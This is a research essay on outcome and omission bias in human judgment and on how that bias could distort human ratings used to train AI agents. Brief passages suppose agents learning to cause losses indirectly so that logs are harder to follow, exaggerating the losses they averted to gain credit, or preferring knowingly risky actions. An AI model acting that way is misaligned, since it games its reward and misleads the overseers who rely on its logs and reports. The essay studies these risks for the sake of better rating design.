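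Ziano, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Perceived morality of direct versus indirect harm*, repeated two of Royzman and Baron's cases with 46 students in Hong Kong and 314 Americans recruited online. In one, an official breaks the rules to deny a former alcoholic a liver transplant, either by lowering the patient's priority score or by raising everyone else's. Participants said which method was more wrong or that the two were equal. Participants in both samples tended to judge the direct method more wrong. The overall effects were *d* = 0.46 and 0.47, compared with 0.70 in the original study.

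The preference was far from unanimous. If an answer scores 1 when the direct method seems worse, −1 when the indirect one does, and 0 when they seem equal, the averages for the two cases were 0.15 and 0.26 among the Americans and 0.33 for both cases in Hong Kong. The students in Hong Kong had taken a course on biases in judgment and still favored indirect harm, so general education about bias may do little to correct this preference in raters.

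An AI agent could face a similar choice when a virus is spreading through a server. It could stop the virus by deleting five infected folders, or run a cleaning tool that removes the virus but destroys the same folders as a side effect. If the losses and the chances of success are the same, the two decisions are equally good. Yet a rater who shares the preference found in these experiments would favor the cleaning tool. An agent trained on many such ratings might learn to cause necessary losses in roundabout ways, which could also make its logs harder to follow.

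This prediction is less certain than the one about omissions. Participants compared two methods side by side, and the direct method involved killing animals or singling out a patient. Deleting a folder doesn't arouse comparable feelings. Royzman and Baron also found that omission bias was weaker for indirect harm, so raters may treat an agent that causes harm as a side effect more like one that stands by.

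### Credit for prevention and credit for repair

Voters don't seem to reward administrators for preventing problems that nobody will ever see. *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009) compared US government spending on natural disasters with election results. Voters rewarded the president's party for spending on disaster relief but not for spending on preparedness, even though Healy and Malhotra estimated that each dollar of preparedness prevented about $15 of later damage.

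Voters may reward disaster relief out of gratitude or self-interest, because it puts money into their communities, and many have probably never heard what their government spent on preparedness. A rater, by contrast, has no stake in the agent's work and can look up what it did. But both can have trouble telling successful preparation from unnecessary preparation, because the two look the same afterwards. If an agent frees up disk space early, the log shows a working server whether or not the disk would otherwise have filled.

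Repair is easier to see, and marketing researchers have asked whether customers whose problem a company has fixed can be more satisfied than customers who had no problem. They call this effect the *service recovery paradox*. The meta-analysis *Service Recovery Paradox* (2007), by de Matos, Henrique and Rossi, found the effect on average for satisfaction, but no reliable effect on customers' intention to buy again, their willingness to recommend the company or their view of its image.

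Part of the extra satisfaction may come from compensation. A hotel guest who gets a free night after a mistake has received something other guests haven't, whereas a rater gains nothing when an agent restores a folder. But the contrast between satisfaction and future behavior is still useful to developers. Customers can enjoy a good recovery without thinking the company is more reliable. Likewise, a rater may admire an agent for rescuing data it had put at risk, yet prefer to give the next job to an agent that never lost the data.

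Raters can't express both views in a single overall score. If they base it mainly on satisfaction, the agent that broke something and fixed it could outscore the agent that checked first. The meta-analysis makes this plausible but doesn't establish it, because a customer's mood after a hotel stay differs greatly from a trained rater's judgment of a log.

### The loss that didn't happen

To judge preparedness, prevention or damage limitation, a rater has to compare what happened with something that didn't. The log records the loss that occurred, with a time and a list of files, but the larger loss that the agent averted can only be predicted. In the disk example, a rater who compares the interrupted deletion with a healthy server sees a loss of 20, while a rater who compares it with what would have happened without the agent sees a gain of 80 from the same decision.

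The same lack of comparisons can also raise a passive agent's rating. If the disk happens not to fail, the rater sees a working server but not the one-in-five chance of failure or the cleanup that a better agent would have completed.

But this can't be the whole explanation. Some participants in the vaccine and brain-damage experiments refused to act even though they knew exactly which risk they could avert. They felt more responsible for the harm they would cause than for the harm they would fail to prevent. Telling raters about the averted loss should correct the errors that come from not knowing about it, but it may leave the reluctance to cause harm largely in place. However, the brain-damage experiment suggests that this reluctance is fairly small when the numbers are clear and the same person bears both risks.

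There is little direct evidence about how people rate damage-limiting actions. Participants in the medical experiments learned the risks but never the outcome. The zoo case compared two ways of accepting the same loss but did not address whether accepting it was right. Healy and Malhotra studied elections, and the service recovery studies measured customers' reactions to companies. No raters in these studies judged an AI agent that accepted a visible loss to prevent a larger one. The prediction that raters would underrate such an agent is plausible, but it combines results from quite different settings.

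Developers can at least show raters what would have happened if the agent had acted differently. They could restore a saved copy of the server from just before the agent intervened, let the faulty program run to the end and attach the result to the trajectory. For a passive agent, they could have a competent agent attempt the same task from the same starting point. Where chance affects the outcome, raters should see the average result of many reruns.

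As with close calls, an independent check should produce the estimate, because an agent credited for averting losses has a reason to exaggerate them. Even an independent replay can reward the wrong behavior if it starts too late. If the agent itself launched the faulty deletion and then stopped it, a replay starting just before it intervened would show that it saved 80, but one starting at the beginning of the task would show that it lost 20.

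## Field records of how luck is rewarded

Most participants in these experiments were not experts in what they judged, and they had little or nothing to lose by judging badly. A football manager who overrates a striker can lose matches and eventually the job. To find out whether luck still sways experts with something at stake, economists look for events in which chance alone separated success from failure. Sport is a good source of these events because leagues record every shot and every line-up.

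### Shots that hit the post

When a football hits a goalpost, it may bounce into the net or back onto the pitch, and no player can aim precisely enough to control which. In *Fooled by Performance Randomness*, Gauriot and Page (2019) compared goals scored off the post with shots from similar places on the pitch that hit the post and stayed out. There were more than 13,000 shots in total, according to their article *Skill vs luck* in The Conversation. Players whose shots went in got significantly more playing time in the following match and higher ratings from journalists and fans, according to the University of Technology Sydney (2019).

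Rewards, like ratings, should depend only on results that are informative about performance, which economists call the informativeness principle. Rewarding a player for a lucky goal breaks this principle, because anyone who saw the shot already knows how well the player struck the ball.

A lucky goal helped a player more if it was critical to the outcome of the match, and if the player was up and coming rather than established. Managers know less about newcomers, so they have good reason to give more weight to new evidence about them, but a bounce off the post is hardly evidence of skill. Raters who have seen an agent only once or twice may overvalue a lucky success in the same way.

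The journalists have a partial defense, because some may use a match rating to record what a player contributed, and a goal counts the same however it went in. The managers are harder to excuse, because they need to predict who will play well when they pick the next team.

*Overrewarding Luck and Lucky Streak* (Yashiki, 2025) measured the same kind of reward in baseball. A long fly ball is a home run if it clears the outfield wall and an out if a fielder catches it. Yashiki analyzed 15,703 balls that came down within 20 feet of the wall in US major-league games between 2015 and 2019. Players who got a home run were about five percentage points more likely to start the next game than players who were out. The two groups had almost the same batting average for the season so far (.256 and .257) and had been about equally likely to start the previous game. The advantage shrank but lasted at least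 ten games.

This comparison isolates luck less well than the goalpost comparison, because a home run may have traveled up to 40 feet farther than an out, and a manager could reasonably see the extra distance as a sign of form.

The reward also seemed to depend on the player's race. White players gained about seven percentage points from a home run near the wall and other players gained about four, although this difference was only marginally significant. About 90% of the managers were white. If raters similarly favor certain companies' agents, hiding the agent's name would be an easy precaution.

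### Narrow wins and narrow losses

In *Sticking with What (Barely) Worked*, Lefgren, Platt and Price (2015) used more than 20,000 NBA games to study how basketball coaches react to the results of their own choices. They checked whether coaches changed their starting line-up after close games.

An earlier working paper on American football by Lefgren, Platt and Price (2011) sets out what a rational coach would do. Suppose a coach is unsure whether the current game plan is better than the alternative. The better plan would give an average score margin of *h* points and the worse one *l* points, and chance spreads individual games around these averages with a standard deviation of σ. If the team finishes with a margin of *P*, then by Bayes' rule:

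odds that the current plan is better = odds before × exp[(*h* − *l*)(2*P* − *h* − *l*) / 2σ²]

The full model also allows the better plan to change between games. Either way, the coach needs only the margin, and knowing whether the team won adds no further information. With made-up values of 4 points for *h* − *l* and 12 points for σ, winning by one point instead of losing by one multiplies the odds by about 1.06, the same as winning by 11 points instead of nine.

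A coach with outcome bias multiplies the odds by an extra factor after any win and divides them by it after any loss. If that factor is 1.5, the odds after a one-point win are about 2.4 times the odds after a one-point loss. Biased coaches will therefore change plans much more often after the narrowest losses than after the narrowest wins, while rational coaches will show no sudden jump in how often they change plans.

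In Behavioral Scientist's *The Blame Game*, Price reports that the NBA coaches were 17% more likely to change the line-up after a close loss than after a close win. BYU's *"Moral victories" might spare you from losing again* reports a larger difference, perhaps because it counts a wider range of games as close. In its account, coaches changed the line-up after a third of narrow losses and a quarter of narrow wins, so even by the larger figure, the result changed only about one decision in twelve.

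Lefgren and colleagues also looked at how often opponents made their free throws, which the coach's team can't block. When opponents made 80% of them instead of 70%, a difference of about 2.5 points in an average game, the coach was half a percentage point more likely to change the line-up. The effect is tiny, but a rational coach wouldn't respond to the opponents' free throws at all. Betting markets couldn't predict which team would be luckier with its free throws, so coaches probably couldn't either.

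Meier, Flepp and Franck (2023), in *Replication*, confirmed the NBA result and found the same pattern in women's professional basketball, college basketball and American football's NFL. The pattern has weakened over time in some cases. In the earlier NFL data, coaches even changed their offensive strategy in response to how well their defense had played.

It is less clear whether the bias belongs to the coaches or to the people who judge them. Earlier work by Lefgren and Platt showed that football clubs fire coaches partly for results outside the coaches' control. In the experiments about Steenland and Straathof, people held a coach who changed nothing after a defeat more responsible for the next defeat than one who had made a change. A coach who replaces a player after an unlucky loss may therefore be trying to keep the job, even if he thinks the old line-up was fine.

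### The next delivery

Physicians also react to their last result. *People use mental shortcuts to make difficult decisions* (Manasvini Singh, The Conversation) describes a 2021 study of more than 86,000 births over 21 years at two academic hospitals. If a patient had complications, her physician was more likely to use the other delivery method, vaginal or cesarean, for the next patient. After a complicated cesarean, physicians were 3.4% more likely to switch to a vaginal delivery, according to a news release on EurekAlert!. *Physicians’ flawed heuristics in the delivery room* (Li and Colby, 2021) reports that the shift was larger after complicated vaginal deliveries.

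The comparison works even if the complications were not bad luck. Two women who give birth one after the other usually have little in common medically, so the first woman's complications are little evidence of which method suits the second.

A tired physician or a crowded ward could cause complications and also affect the next decision. Singh adjusted for fatigue, the number of patients and similarities between them, and the effect remained in 2,560 versions of the analysis. Fatigue and crowding also don't easily explain the direction of the switch. They might make physicians quicker to operate, but they wouldn't make them more likely to choose a vaginal delivery after a complicated cesarean.

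Switching delivery methods was associated with slightly worse results for patients, including a higher probability that the mother or baby died. But physicians may have switched without thinking their previous decision was wrong. Li and Colby suggest that a recent, upsetting complication is easy to remember, and that a physician who fears a repeat may look for symptoms that justify the other method. The study is therefore better evidence that results affect experts' next choices than that they affect experts' ratings.

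### Which near-misses airlines learn from

Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley (2016), in *Airline Safety Improvement Through Experience with Near‐Misses*, studied US commercial airlines, which have very few accidents. Airlines improved their safety after their own and other airlines' accidents, according to The Daily Universe's *BYU study shows inspecting airline near misses could improve safety* (2016). After near-misses, they improved only when there were obvious signs of serious risk.

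Claims Journal's *Airlines Aren't Learning Enough From Near Misses* (2016) reports that airlines paid attention to fires on board and ice on the wings, which had caused accidents before. They did not look closely at events that had yet to cause one, such as a plane rolling on the runway when it should have been stationary. None of these near-misses ended in an accident, so the airlines were responding to whether that type of event had caused one in the past. The fires and ice resemble the vulnerable near-misses in the experiments, and events like the rolling plane resemble the resilient ones.

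Airlines would probably improve after an unusually bad period anyway, as their luck returned to normal, but that doesn't explain why they improved after other airlines' accidents. A more serious problem is that the near-misses may have differed in how dangerous they were. The official definition, which Georgetown University quotes, covers any occurrence short of an accident that "affected or could have affected the safety of operation", so some of the events airlines ignored may have involved little danger.

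Developers who write rating guidelines could make the same mistake as the airlines if they list only errors that have already caused serious incidents. Madsen recommends also watching for events that the industry once considered unacceptable but now sees often. For AI agents, skipped checks are an obvious candidate to watch.

### Are the experts learning something real?

Coaches and physicians know things that are missing from economists' data, so an apparent reaction to luck could be a reaction to evidence. If so, the results should predict later performance. But according to Page, the players who scored off the post did not perform significantly better on average than those who hit it and missed. NBA teams that won by one point and teams that lost by one point had almost the same winning records over the previous five games, and also over the next five. The earlier games are the better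 evidence, because the losing teams might have done worse afterwards if their coaches had changed nothing.

Other evidence suggests that the changes didn't help. Lefgren and colleagues estimate that hasty changes led to about one extra loss per season for each NBA team. Nüesch and Haas (2012) found in *Empirical evidence on the “Never Change a Winning Team” heuristic* that coaches in the top German football league changed fewer players after wins than after losses. Teams whose coaches kept winning lineups unchanged did not win significantly more often.

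NBA coaches changed their line-ups more after losses, even when the loss was expected, and NFL coaches responded as much to expected successes as to unexpected ones. A rational coach would respond mainly to surprises, since an expected loss gives little new information about the line-up.

A physician who had learned something real about cesareans would still know it a week later, and would have learned from earlier patients too. Singh found that only the most recent delivery mattered, and that its effect disappeared if the next one was more than 72 hours later. The baseball effect lasted longer, but that may be partly because a player who starts one game gets another chance to earn a place in the next.

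The airlines' case is harder to judge. Ice on the wings has caused accidents, so it is reasonable to worry more about ice than about a type of event that has never caused one. But when accidents are rare, a clean history is weak evidence of safety. If a type of event has happened 1,000 times without an accident, the true accident rate could still be as high as about 3 in 1,000. So even if the airlines were right to rank the familiar dangers first, they may have been wrong to learn almost nothing from the others.

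Evidence that experience reduces outcome bias is mixed. Yashiki estimated that the advantage of a lucky hit fell by 0.25 to 0.48 percentage points for each year a baseball manager had spent in charge, but only one of the four estimates was significant at the 5% level. At those rates, a manager would need roughly 20 to 35 years to lose the bias completely. Experienced physicians, however, switched methods more often than less experienced colleagues, and BYU reports that no coach in the NBA sample was immune.

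Experience and high stakes therefore don't remove the bias, though better information may reduce it. Meier and colleagues found that the bias declined in some leagues, which Yashiki notes is consistent with the spread of more detailed data and analysis. Raters of AI agents have fewer chances to correct themselves than coaches do. A coach sees the next game within days, but a rater may never learn whether an agent they approved later destroyed somebody's files.

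### Field records and written cases

The result could have more influence in a written case than in real life because it is one of only a few facts. Field records largely answer this objection. A football manager has usually watched the whole match and many earlier ones, yet a bounce off the post still affects who plays next. Raters may therefore give weight to the result even when a long trajectory contains plenty of better evidence. Unlike questionnaires, field records can also show how long the effect lasts and what losses it causes.

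Field records show people's decisions more often than their opinions. A manager will start a star player in the next game whether or not the player's last hit cleared the wall, so a small effect on line-ups could conceal a larger effect on what managers think. The cause of this effect is also easier to study in a laboratory. In the experiments in *Chance Neglect in Performance Judgments* (Hong and Henrich, 2026), people underestimated the role of chance and gave too much credit or blame to skill and effort.

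The most important gap in these studies is that they don't show whether luck can make a reckless action look better than a careful one. They show that luck affects rewards for nearly identical actions, but neither hitting the post nor winning narrowly is reckless. Experimenters can test this directly by making one option clearly worse. Lefgren and colleagues describe an experiment by Ratner and Herbst in which most students first chose the investment with the higher expected return. Of those who then had a bad result, 23% switched to the worse investment, compared with 2% of those who had a good result.

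Developers could combine the strengths of both methods by looking in their own logs for cases where luck decides the outcome, as it does when a shot hits the goalpost. One candidate is the locked folder from the near-miss examples. If only timing determines whether the folder is locked, some runs will end in a loss and others won't, although the agent made the same mistake in all of them. The difference in ratings between the two groups would show how much raters reward luck in their normal work. Developers should first check that the groups were alike until the agent reached the folder, as Yashiki did with the batters. They could then add runs in which the agent checked the folder before deleting it, to see whether a lucky deletion can be rated higher than a careful one.

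## Studies in which the one judged is a machine

The players, coaches and physicians in the field records were people, and raters may hold software to a different standard. If raters are equally harsh on all machines, this does little harm to training, because every trajectory in the training data comes from a machine. All the ratings drop by the same amount, and pairwise comparisons don't change. Training suffers only if the harshness depends on how the run ended or on whether the agent acted, for instance if raters forgive a human administrator for an unlucky outcome but don't forgive an agent for the same outcome.

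### Crediting a robot for your own success

Gurney and colleagues reanalyzed two online experiments in which people searched a series of dangerous places with a simulated robot. The robot entered each place first and recommended going in with or without protective gear. The gear always worked, and anyone who met a threat without it died in the simulation. The researchers had scripted the robot's sensor readings, including its mistakes, so participants with the same version of the robot got the same advice. Some did better than others only because they chose differently when to follow it.

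Afterwards, participants rated the robot's ability, benevolence and integrity on seven-point scales, using statements such as "The robot is concerned about my welfare." Gurney and colleagues fitted this model to the ratings:

rating = constant + *b* × (share of choices that were correct) + *c* × (share of advice followed) + adjustment for the version of the robot

The coefficient *b* is the predicted difference between someone who always chose correctly and someone who never did, if both followed the advice equally often and had the same version of the robot.

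| Trait | *b* with 24 choices (199 people) | *b* with 45 choices (159 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Ability | 0.12 (not significant; only 78 people) | 3.03 |
| Benevolence | 3.02 | 4.52 |
| Integrity | 1.91 | −0.71 (not significant) |

In practice, no two people's records differ by all 24 or 45 choices, so the difference in rating per choice is more useful. Each additional correct choice was associated with a benevolence rating 3.02/24 = 0.13 points higher in the shorter experiment and 4.52/45 = 0.10 points higher in the longer one. Someone who got ten more of the 45 choices right would rate the same robot about one point more benevolent.

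Only the benevolence result appeared in both experiments. In the shorter experiment, too few people completed the ability questions to detect much. In the longer one, the coefficient for ability was significant, but adding the two measures of people's choices didn't significantly improve the model (*p* = 0.08). The integrity scale had just three questions.

The design is also correlational. Gurney and colleagues took the data from studies of how a robot should explain itself, and nobody assigned participants to do well or badly. People who worked out when to ignore the robot may have paid closer attention to it, or liked it more to begin with. In the shorter experiment, half of the robots never made a mistake, so following their advice was the same as choosing correctly. The separate effect of correct choices in that experiment can therefore be estimated only from the participants who had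 a faulty robot.

Because these participants credited the robot with the results of their own choices, the finding applies mainly to ratings from users, who steer an agent and then score it.

### The robot that got away with it

Stuart and Kneer (2021), in *Guilty Artificial Minds*, tested a case much closer to the unchecked deletion. In their story, Jarvis manages a farm's potato fields and uses a new fertilizer that pollutes the groundwater. In one ending, the season is dry and many people nearby become seriously ill, while in the other, heavy rain dilutes the fertilizer and nobody becomes ill. Depending on the version, Jarvis is an employee, a company or a robot that makes its own decisions, and either knew or didn't know about the pollution. Each of the 513 participants read one of the twelve versions and rated how wrong the action was and how much blame Jarvis deserved.

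Knowledge mattered far more than any other factor. Participants found the action about equally wrong whoever did it, and the weather had only a small effect on that judgment. But when people fell ill, participants blamed the robot less than the employee or the company. They also blamed it less than they blamed the robot whose fertilizer the rain had washed away, which Stuart and Kneer call the *inverse outcome effect*.

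Stuart and Kneer suspect that after a disaster people want to hold a human responsible, and avoid blaming the robot because that would excuse the human. If nobody is ill, people would have no such reason to avoid blaming the robot. Stuart and Kneer warn that an AI agent that learns from people's blame could come to prefer situations in which it knowingly runs a higher risk of harming them.

The evidence for a reversal is weak. Each version had only about 43 readers. The difference between the lucky and the unlucky robot was barely significant when the robot knew about the pollution (*p* = 0.047) and not significant when it didn't (*p* = 0.078). The result also didn't change how much people blamed an employee or company that knew, so the story may be a poor test of how luck affects judgments of anyone who knowingly takes a risk.

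Asking a rater to assign blame is also odd, because picking the better of two trajectories doesn't require deciding who should answer for the damage. The warning applies more to developers who train on comments in ordinary language. After a disaster, a user may write that the company should never have released the agent, which is a fair complaint but doesn't criticize what the agent did.

### Intentions and results

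In *How Humans Judge Machines*, Hidalgo, Orghian and colleagues (2021) concluded nearly the opposite, that people judge humans by their intentions and machines by their results. They showed dozens of short stories to 5,904 people in the United States. Each participant read about either a person or a machine doing the same thing.

Hidalgo and colleagues asked participants to judge a politician or an algorithm responding to a tsunami that was approaching a town of 10,000 people. The decision maker could save half of them for certain or try to evacuate everyone, with a 50% chance of success. Each participant read only one ending. When the evacuation failed, participants liked the politician more than the algorithm and thought the politician's decision more morally right. When the decision maker took the sure option, participants rated the politician and the algorithm almost identically. The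 results were similar for a forest fire and a hurricane.

They suggest that people see a politician who tries to save everyone as well-meaning, but an algorithm that tries and fails as defective. That could explain the ratings after the failed evacuation, but participants also rated the politician much more favorably when the evacuation succeeded. If they had judged the algorithm purely by its result, they should have given it as much credit as the politician for saving the whole town. It seems more likely that they disliked an algorithm that gambles with lives, whatever the outcome.

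Raters with the same dislike would mark down a lucky agent as well as an unlucky one, which would help with the unchecked deletion. But they might also mark down agents for reasonable risks, since the evacuation was no worse on average than the sure option.

The general claim rests on a regression over more than 27,000 responses. It predicts how wrong participants found an action from how harmful (*H*) and how intentional (*I*) they thought it was, on scales from 0 to 1. Leaving out the constants, the results were:

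wrongness of a machine's action = 0.345*H* − 0.168*I* + 0.303*HI*

wrongness of a person's action = 0.182*H* − 0.163*I* + 0.513*HI*

Because of the last term, harm can count for more when an action looks deliberate. For a pure accident (*I* = 0), going from no harm to the greatest harm adds 0.345 to the wrongness of a machine's action and 0.182 to that of a person's. For a fully deliberate action (*I* = 1), it adds 0.648 for the machine and 0.695 for the person. Harm therefore counts more against a machine than against a person when *I* is below about 0.78, and slightly less when *I* is above that.

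Scientific American's *Why We Forgive Humans More Readily Than Machines* goes further and calls intent irrelevant to how people judge machines. But the coefficient of 0.303 shows that intent does matter for machines, though less than for people.

The regression also doesn't test the effect of luck, because it compares stories about different events rather than two endings of the same story. Hidalgo and colleagues call using perceived harm and intention this way a "heroic assumption," because both depend on whether a person or a machine acted.

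Their stories about accidents are more informative for agent ratings. In one, an excavator, either driven by a human or autonomous, digs through an undetected grave. Participants found the accident more harmful and more wrong when the machine was autonomous. They also judged a driverless car more harshly than a human driver when a pedestrian ran into the road or a falling tree forced the car to swerve. Raters might be similarly harsh on an agent that destroys an important file after making every reasonable check.

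Other research on driving is mixed. Stuart and Kneer cite a study by Hong in which people blamed AI drivers more than human drivers for the same accidents, and the difference grew with the harm. With the polluting robot, by contrast, harm reduced the blame. Hidalgo and colleagues mention work in which people blamed human drivers more than autonomous vehicles. They point out that those accidents came from mistakes, while the accidents in their own stories had outside causes. People may therefore be less willing to excuse a machine for bad luck than for an error, whereas ratings of decision quality should penalize errors and excuse bad luck.

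### When a machine stands by

People usually judge other people leniently for harmful inaction. *Which Robot Am I Thinking About?* (Malle and Scheutz, 2016) followed up an earlier finding that they might not be as lenient with robots. In the study's scenario, a train carrying four miners has lost its brakes and is about to hit a wall. A repairman or a machine can save them by diverting the train onto a side track, where it will kill one other miner. In a later version, the way to stop the train is to drop a heavy cart in front of it. The table gives the average blame for each decision, with higher numbers meaning more blame.

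| Version | Person intervened | Person stood by | Robot intervened | Robot stood by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment, picture of a mechanical-looking robot | 47.9 | 27.8 | 24.0 | 31.4 |
| Third experiment, text only | 53.0 | 22.3 | 26.4 | 26.4 |
| Third experiment, picture of a mechanical-looking robot | 49.9 | 32.2 | 33.6 | 38.7 |

Participants blamed the person much more for intervening, whereas they blamed the robot equally for both decisions or slightly more for standing by. But this difference did not replicate in the second experiment, the largest with 941 people. Participants there blamed both agents more for intervening, the person by 18.1 points and the robot by 13.4. In the first experiment, the contrast also disappeared when the text drew attention to the miner on the side track. Hidalgo and colleagues repeated the test with 200 people and found only a slight, non-significant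 difference in the same direction.

Even if the effect is real, people care about more than how many lives a machine saves. *Innocence over utilitarianism* reports eight experiments with 3,752 people on rescues in which doing nothing was not an option. Participants thought better of a robot that rescued one innocent victim of an accident than of a robot that rescued the two people who had caused it.

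Malle and Scheutz found the contrast only for a mechanical-looking robot. Participants judged a humanlike robot and a stationary "AI" much as they judged the repairman, blaming each more for intervening than for not intervening. An agent that works on a server has no body, so the stationary AI is the closest match, and the result for it suggests raters will show ordinary omission bias. However, Malle and Scheutz thought most people had no clear mental picture of an AI and might not know how to evaluate one. People who now use language models every day may judge an AI differently.

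In the table, the robot got 16 to 27 points less blame than the person for diverting the train, a damage-limiting action, but only 4 to 7 points more for standing by. Some participants refused to blame a machine at all, often by setting the scale to zero. They made up 35.5% of participants in the first experiment and 23% in the third. Their zeros lower both of the robot's averages, so without them the gap would probably be smaller for diverting the train and larger for standing by.

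Ratings also depended on the question asked. In the first experiment, participants also rated how far they would trust and rely on each agent, and how intelligent and well liked it seemed. Both people and machines scored higher on these questions when they intervened. Participants blamed the repairman more if he diverted the train, but they would also rather have worked with him if he did. Raters could therefore mark down an agent that limits damage when asked about blame, and still prefer it when asked which agent they would rely on.

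The reason for standing by may also matter. Stuart and Kneer describe a study by van der Woerdt and Haselager in which people blamed robots more when a failure seemed to come from lack of effort than when it seemed to come from lack of ability. Raters may have more sympathy for an agent that stops because a tool is broken than for one that could have continued, and that would be reasonable.

### Blaming the wrong part

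Many systems combine several AI agents, or one agent with separate parts, and a rater has to work out which of them went wrong. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) reports five studies on variations of one incident. In the basic version, a user asks an AI system to make money, and the system does it by hacking bank accounts. On a scale from 0 to 100, participants rated the AI's blame at 78 and the user's at 45. When the user had explicitly ordered the hacking, they rated the AI's blame at 47 and the user's at 87.

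Carro and Lagnado also reversed the roles. A person who hacked accounts on an AI's orders received a blame rating of 87, 40 points more than an AI that did the same on a person's orders. People seem to accept obedience as an excuse much more readily for a machine than for a human. Raters may therefore be too lenient toward an agent that carries out a reckless instruction when it could have asked the user to confirm it.

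Another of the studies split the AI into a language model, which planned the hack, and a tool, which carried it out as the model directed. The user had again asked only for money. Participants blamed the tool more (79) than the model (70). The split also reduced the user's blame from 50 to 28, even though the user had done nothing different. If a developer trains the planning and executing parts on separate ratings, the executing part could receive too much of the correction.

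Every version of this incident ends in theft, so the studies can't show whether a better result would have changed the ratings. *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback* compares good and bad results in a naval game with 26 participants. Each player had five aircraft and two AI advisers, one for defense and one for attack. A game lasted up to seven minutes, with one decision a minute, and players saw their final score at the end.

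The score depended mainly on when players launched their defenders. Launching them late and a few at a time worked best. But after a bad game, players who had attacked early often switched to attacking late without changing their defense. They were more likely to attack early again after a good game. Heavy losses also led players to choose more cautious strategies overall.

The researchers inferred misplaced blame from these changes in play. They had asked players how much they trusted each adviser but did not analyze the answers. A player who holds back aircraft after a defeat may just be trying something new. Still, the game illustrates a problem that any rater of a long trajectory faces. A rater who knows that a run ended badly may mark down its boldest step and overlook a dull early mistake that caused the failure. Rating every step won't prevent this if the rater already knows the ending.

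### Comparing the findings

| Case | How people judged the machine | What seems to have mattered |
|---|---|---|
| Robot adviser | Higher when the participant had done well | Results, even those the robot didn't cause |
| Robot that polluted groundwater | Less blame after harm than after a lucky escape | Perhaps the search for a responsible human |
| Algorithm that gambled on an evacuation | Less favorably than a politician, after success and failure | Taking the risk |
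| Accidents with an outside cause | More harshly than a person | Harm, with little allowance for bad luck |
| Mechanical-looking robot and the runaway train | Much less blame than a person for intervening, slightly more for standing by | The number of lives, in some experiments |

The finding about the robot that knew about the pollution conflicts less with Hidalgo and colleagues' data than it seems to. The robot took its risk deliberately, and in their data people judge deliberate and very harmful actions more harshly when a person commits them than when a machine does. This fits the finding that the robot got less blame than the employee after people fell ill. It can't explain why the robot got less blame after harm than after none, because in the regression more harm never improves people's judgment of a machine's action.

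None of these studies told people the odds a machine faced when it made a clearly poor decision, varied only the result, and asked how good the decision was. Until a study does this, a developer should assume that outcome bias affects ratings of machines and treat its size as unknown. There is even weaker evidence that people are less forgiving of a machine than of a person for failing to act, and it comes from studies of robots that don't resemble a software agent.

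### What moral dilemmas leave out

In the train dilemma, somebody dies whatever the machine does, and the text states the consequences of both choices, whereas an agent with a full disk can check the files before acting. A robot that won't kill one miner to save four also has a serious moral reason to stand by, which an agent that lets the disk fill up usually lacks. How people judge the robot is therefore poor evidence of how they would rate a cautious but passive agent.

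Participants in these studies also judged a single event and knew their answers would change nothing. Raters read many runs of similar tasks. A rater who has just seen ten agents check before deleting will notice when the eleventh doesn't, whereas a participant who reads one short story has nothing to compare it with. Raters may also know their scores will affect what the agent does next, which could make them focus less on who deserves blame and more on which behavior they want repeated.

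Trajectories also include the agent's reasoning, which most of the stories lacked. Stuart and Kneer cite work by Shank and DeSanti in which information about an AI system's algorithm led people to attribute more of a mind to it and to blame it more. Pages of first-person reasoning might have a stronger effect. If so, raters would judge agents more as they judge people, and the experiments on physicians and gamblers would be a better guide to their ratings than those on robots.

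A developer could test whether results about people apply to AI agents by giving raters the same log, labeled as the work of either a human contractor or an AI agent. Some raters would see a good ending and others a bad one, and the agent would act in some logs and stand by in others. If the label changed the gap in ratings between good and bad endings, or between acting and standing by, the developer would know not to rely on results about people for that bias. A lower average rating under the AI label would matter little if these gaps stayed the same.

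## What people reward when they compare trajectories

In the studies of robots and algorithms, participants judged stories for which nobody could calculate a correct rating. Researchers who study reward learning can avoid this problem by building a small artificial world, deciding what each event in it is worth, and teaching those values to volunteers, who then compare short segments of an agent's path. The researchers can calculate how good every move was and tell whether the volunteers chose the better decisions or the better results. These experiments come closest to the ratings that train agents, but in nearly all of them each move has only one possible result, so the agent can't be lucky.

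### Partial return, regret and luck

*Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017) made this kind of training popular. To fit a reward function to people's choices between segments, an algorithm needs a *preference model*, a formula for how rewards lead to choices. The usual one is

probability of choosing segment 1 = 1 / (1 + e^(*S*₂ − *S*₁))

where *S*₁ and *S*₂ are the scores of the two segments. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, and a lead of two points gives 88%.

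Most researchers take a segment's *partial return* as its score. This is the sum of the rewards collected within the segment, whether by skill or by luck. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, propose using *regret* instead, which is how far the segment's actions fell short of the best available ones. Let *V*(*s*) be the total reward an agent in situation *s* can expect if it acts as well as possible from then on. Let *Q*(*s*, *a*) be the total it can expect if it first takes action *a* and then acts as well as possible. If *r* is the reward for a single step, then

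partial return = sum of *r* over all steps

regret = sum of [*V*(*s*) − *Q*(*s*, *a*)] over all steps

The score in the preference model is then minus the regret, so that less regret is better.

In the disk example, the best option is to check and then delete, so *V* is 8. An unchecked deletion has a *Q* of −1, so its regret is 8 − (−1) = 9 however it turns out. Its partial return is 10 if the files were worthless and −100 if one of them was important.

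The luck in a step is the difference between what the agent got and what it could expect from its action:

luck = [*r* + *V*(*s*′)] − *Q*(*s*, *a*)

Here *s*′ is the situation after the step. The formula includes its value because a lucky step may put the agent in a better position instead of bringing an immediate reward. After a lucky deletion, the job is done and no reward remains, so *V*(*s*′) is 0 and the luck is 10 + 0 − (−1) = 11. After an unlucky deletion, the luck is −100 + 0 − (−1) = −99. These cancel out when weighted by their probabilities (0.9 × 11 − 0.1 × 99 = 0), but a rater who sees one run sees only one of the two outcomes.

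Subtracting regret from luck gives a third possible score:

luck − regret = *r* + *V*(*s*′) − *V*(*s*)

Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, call this the *change in expected return*. It measures how much better or worse off the agent is after the step than it could have expected to be before. The table applies all the scores to the disk example, treating each case as a single step.

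| What the agent did | Partial return | Change in expected return | Luck | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deleted without checking, and got away with it | 10 | 2 | 11 | 9 |
| Deleted without checking, and destroyed something important | −100 | −108 | −99 | 9 |
| Checked, then deleted | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
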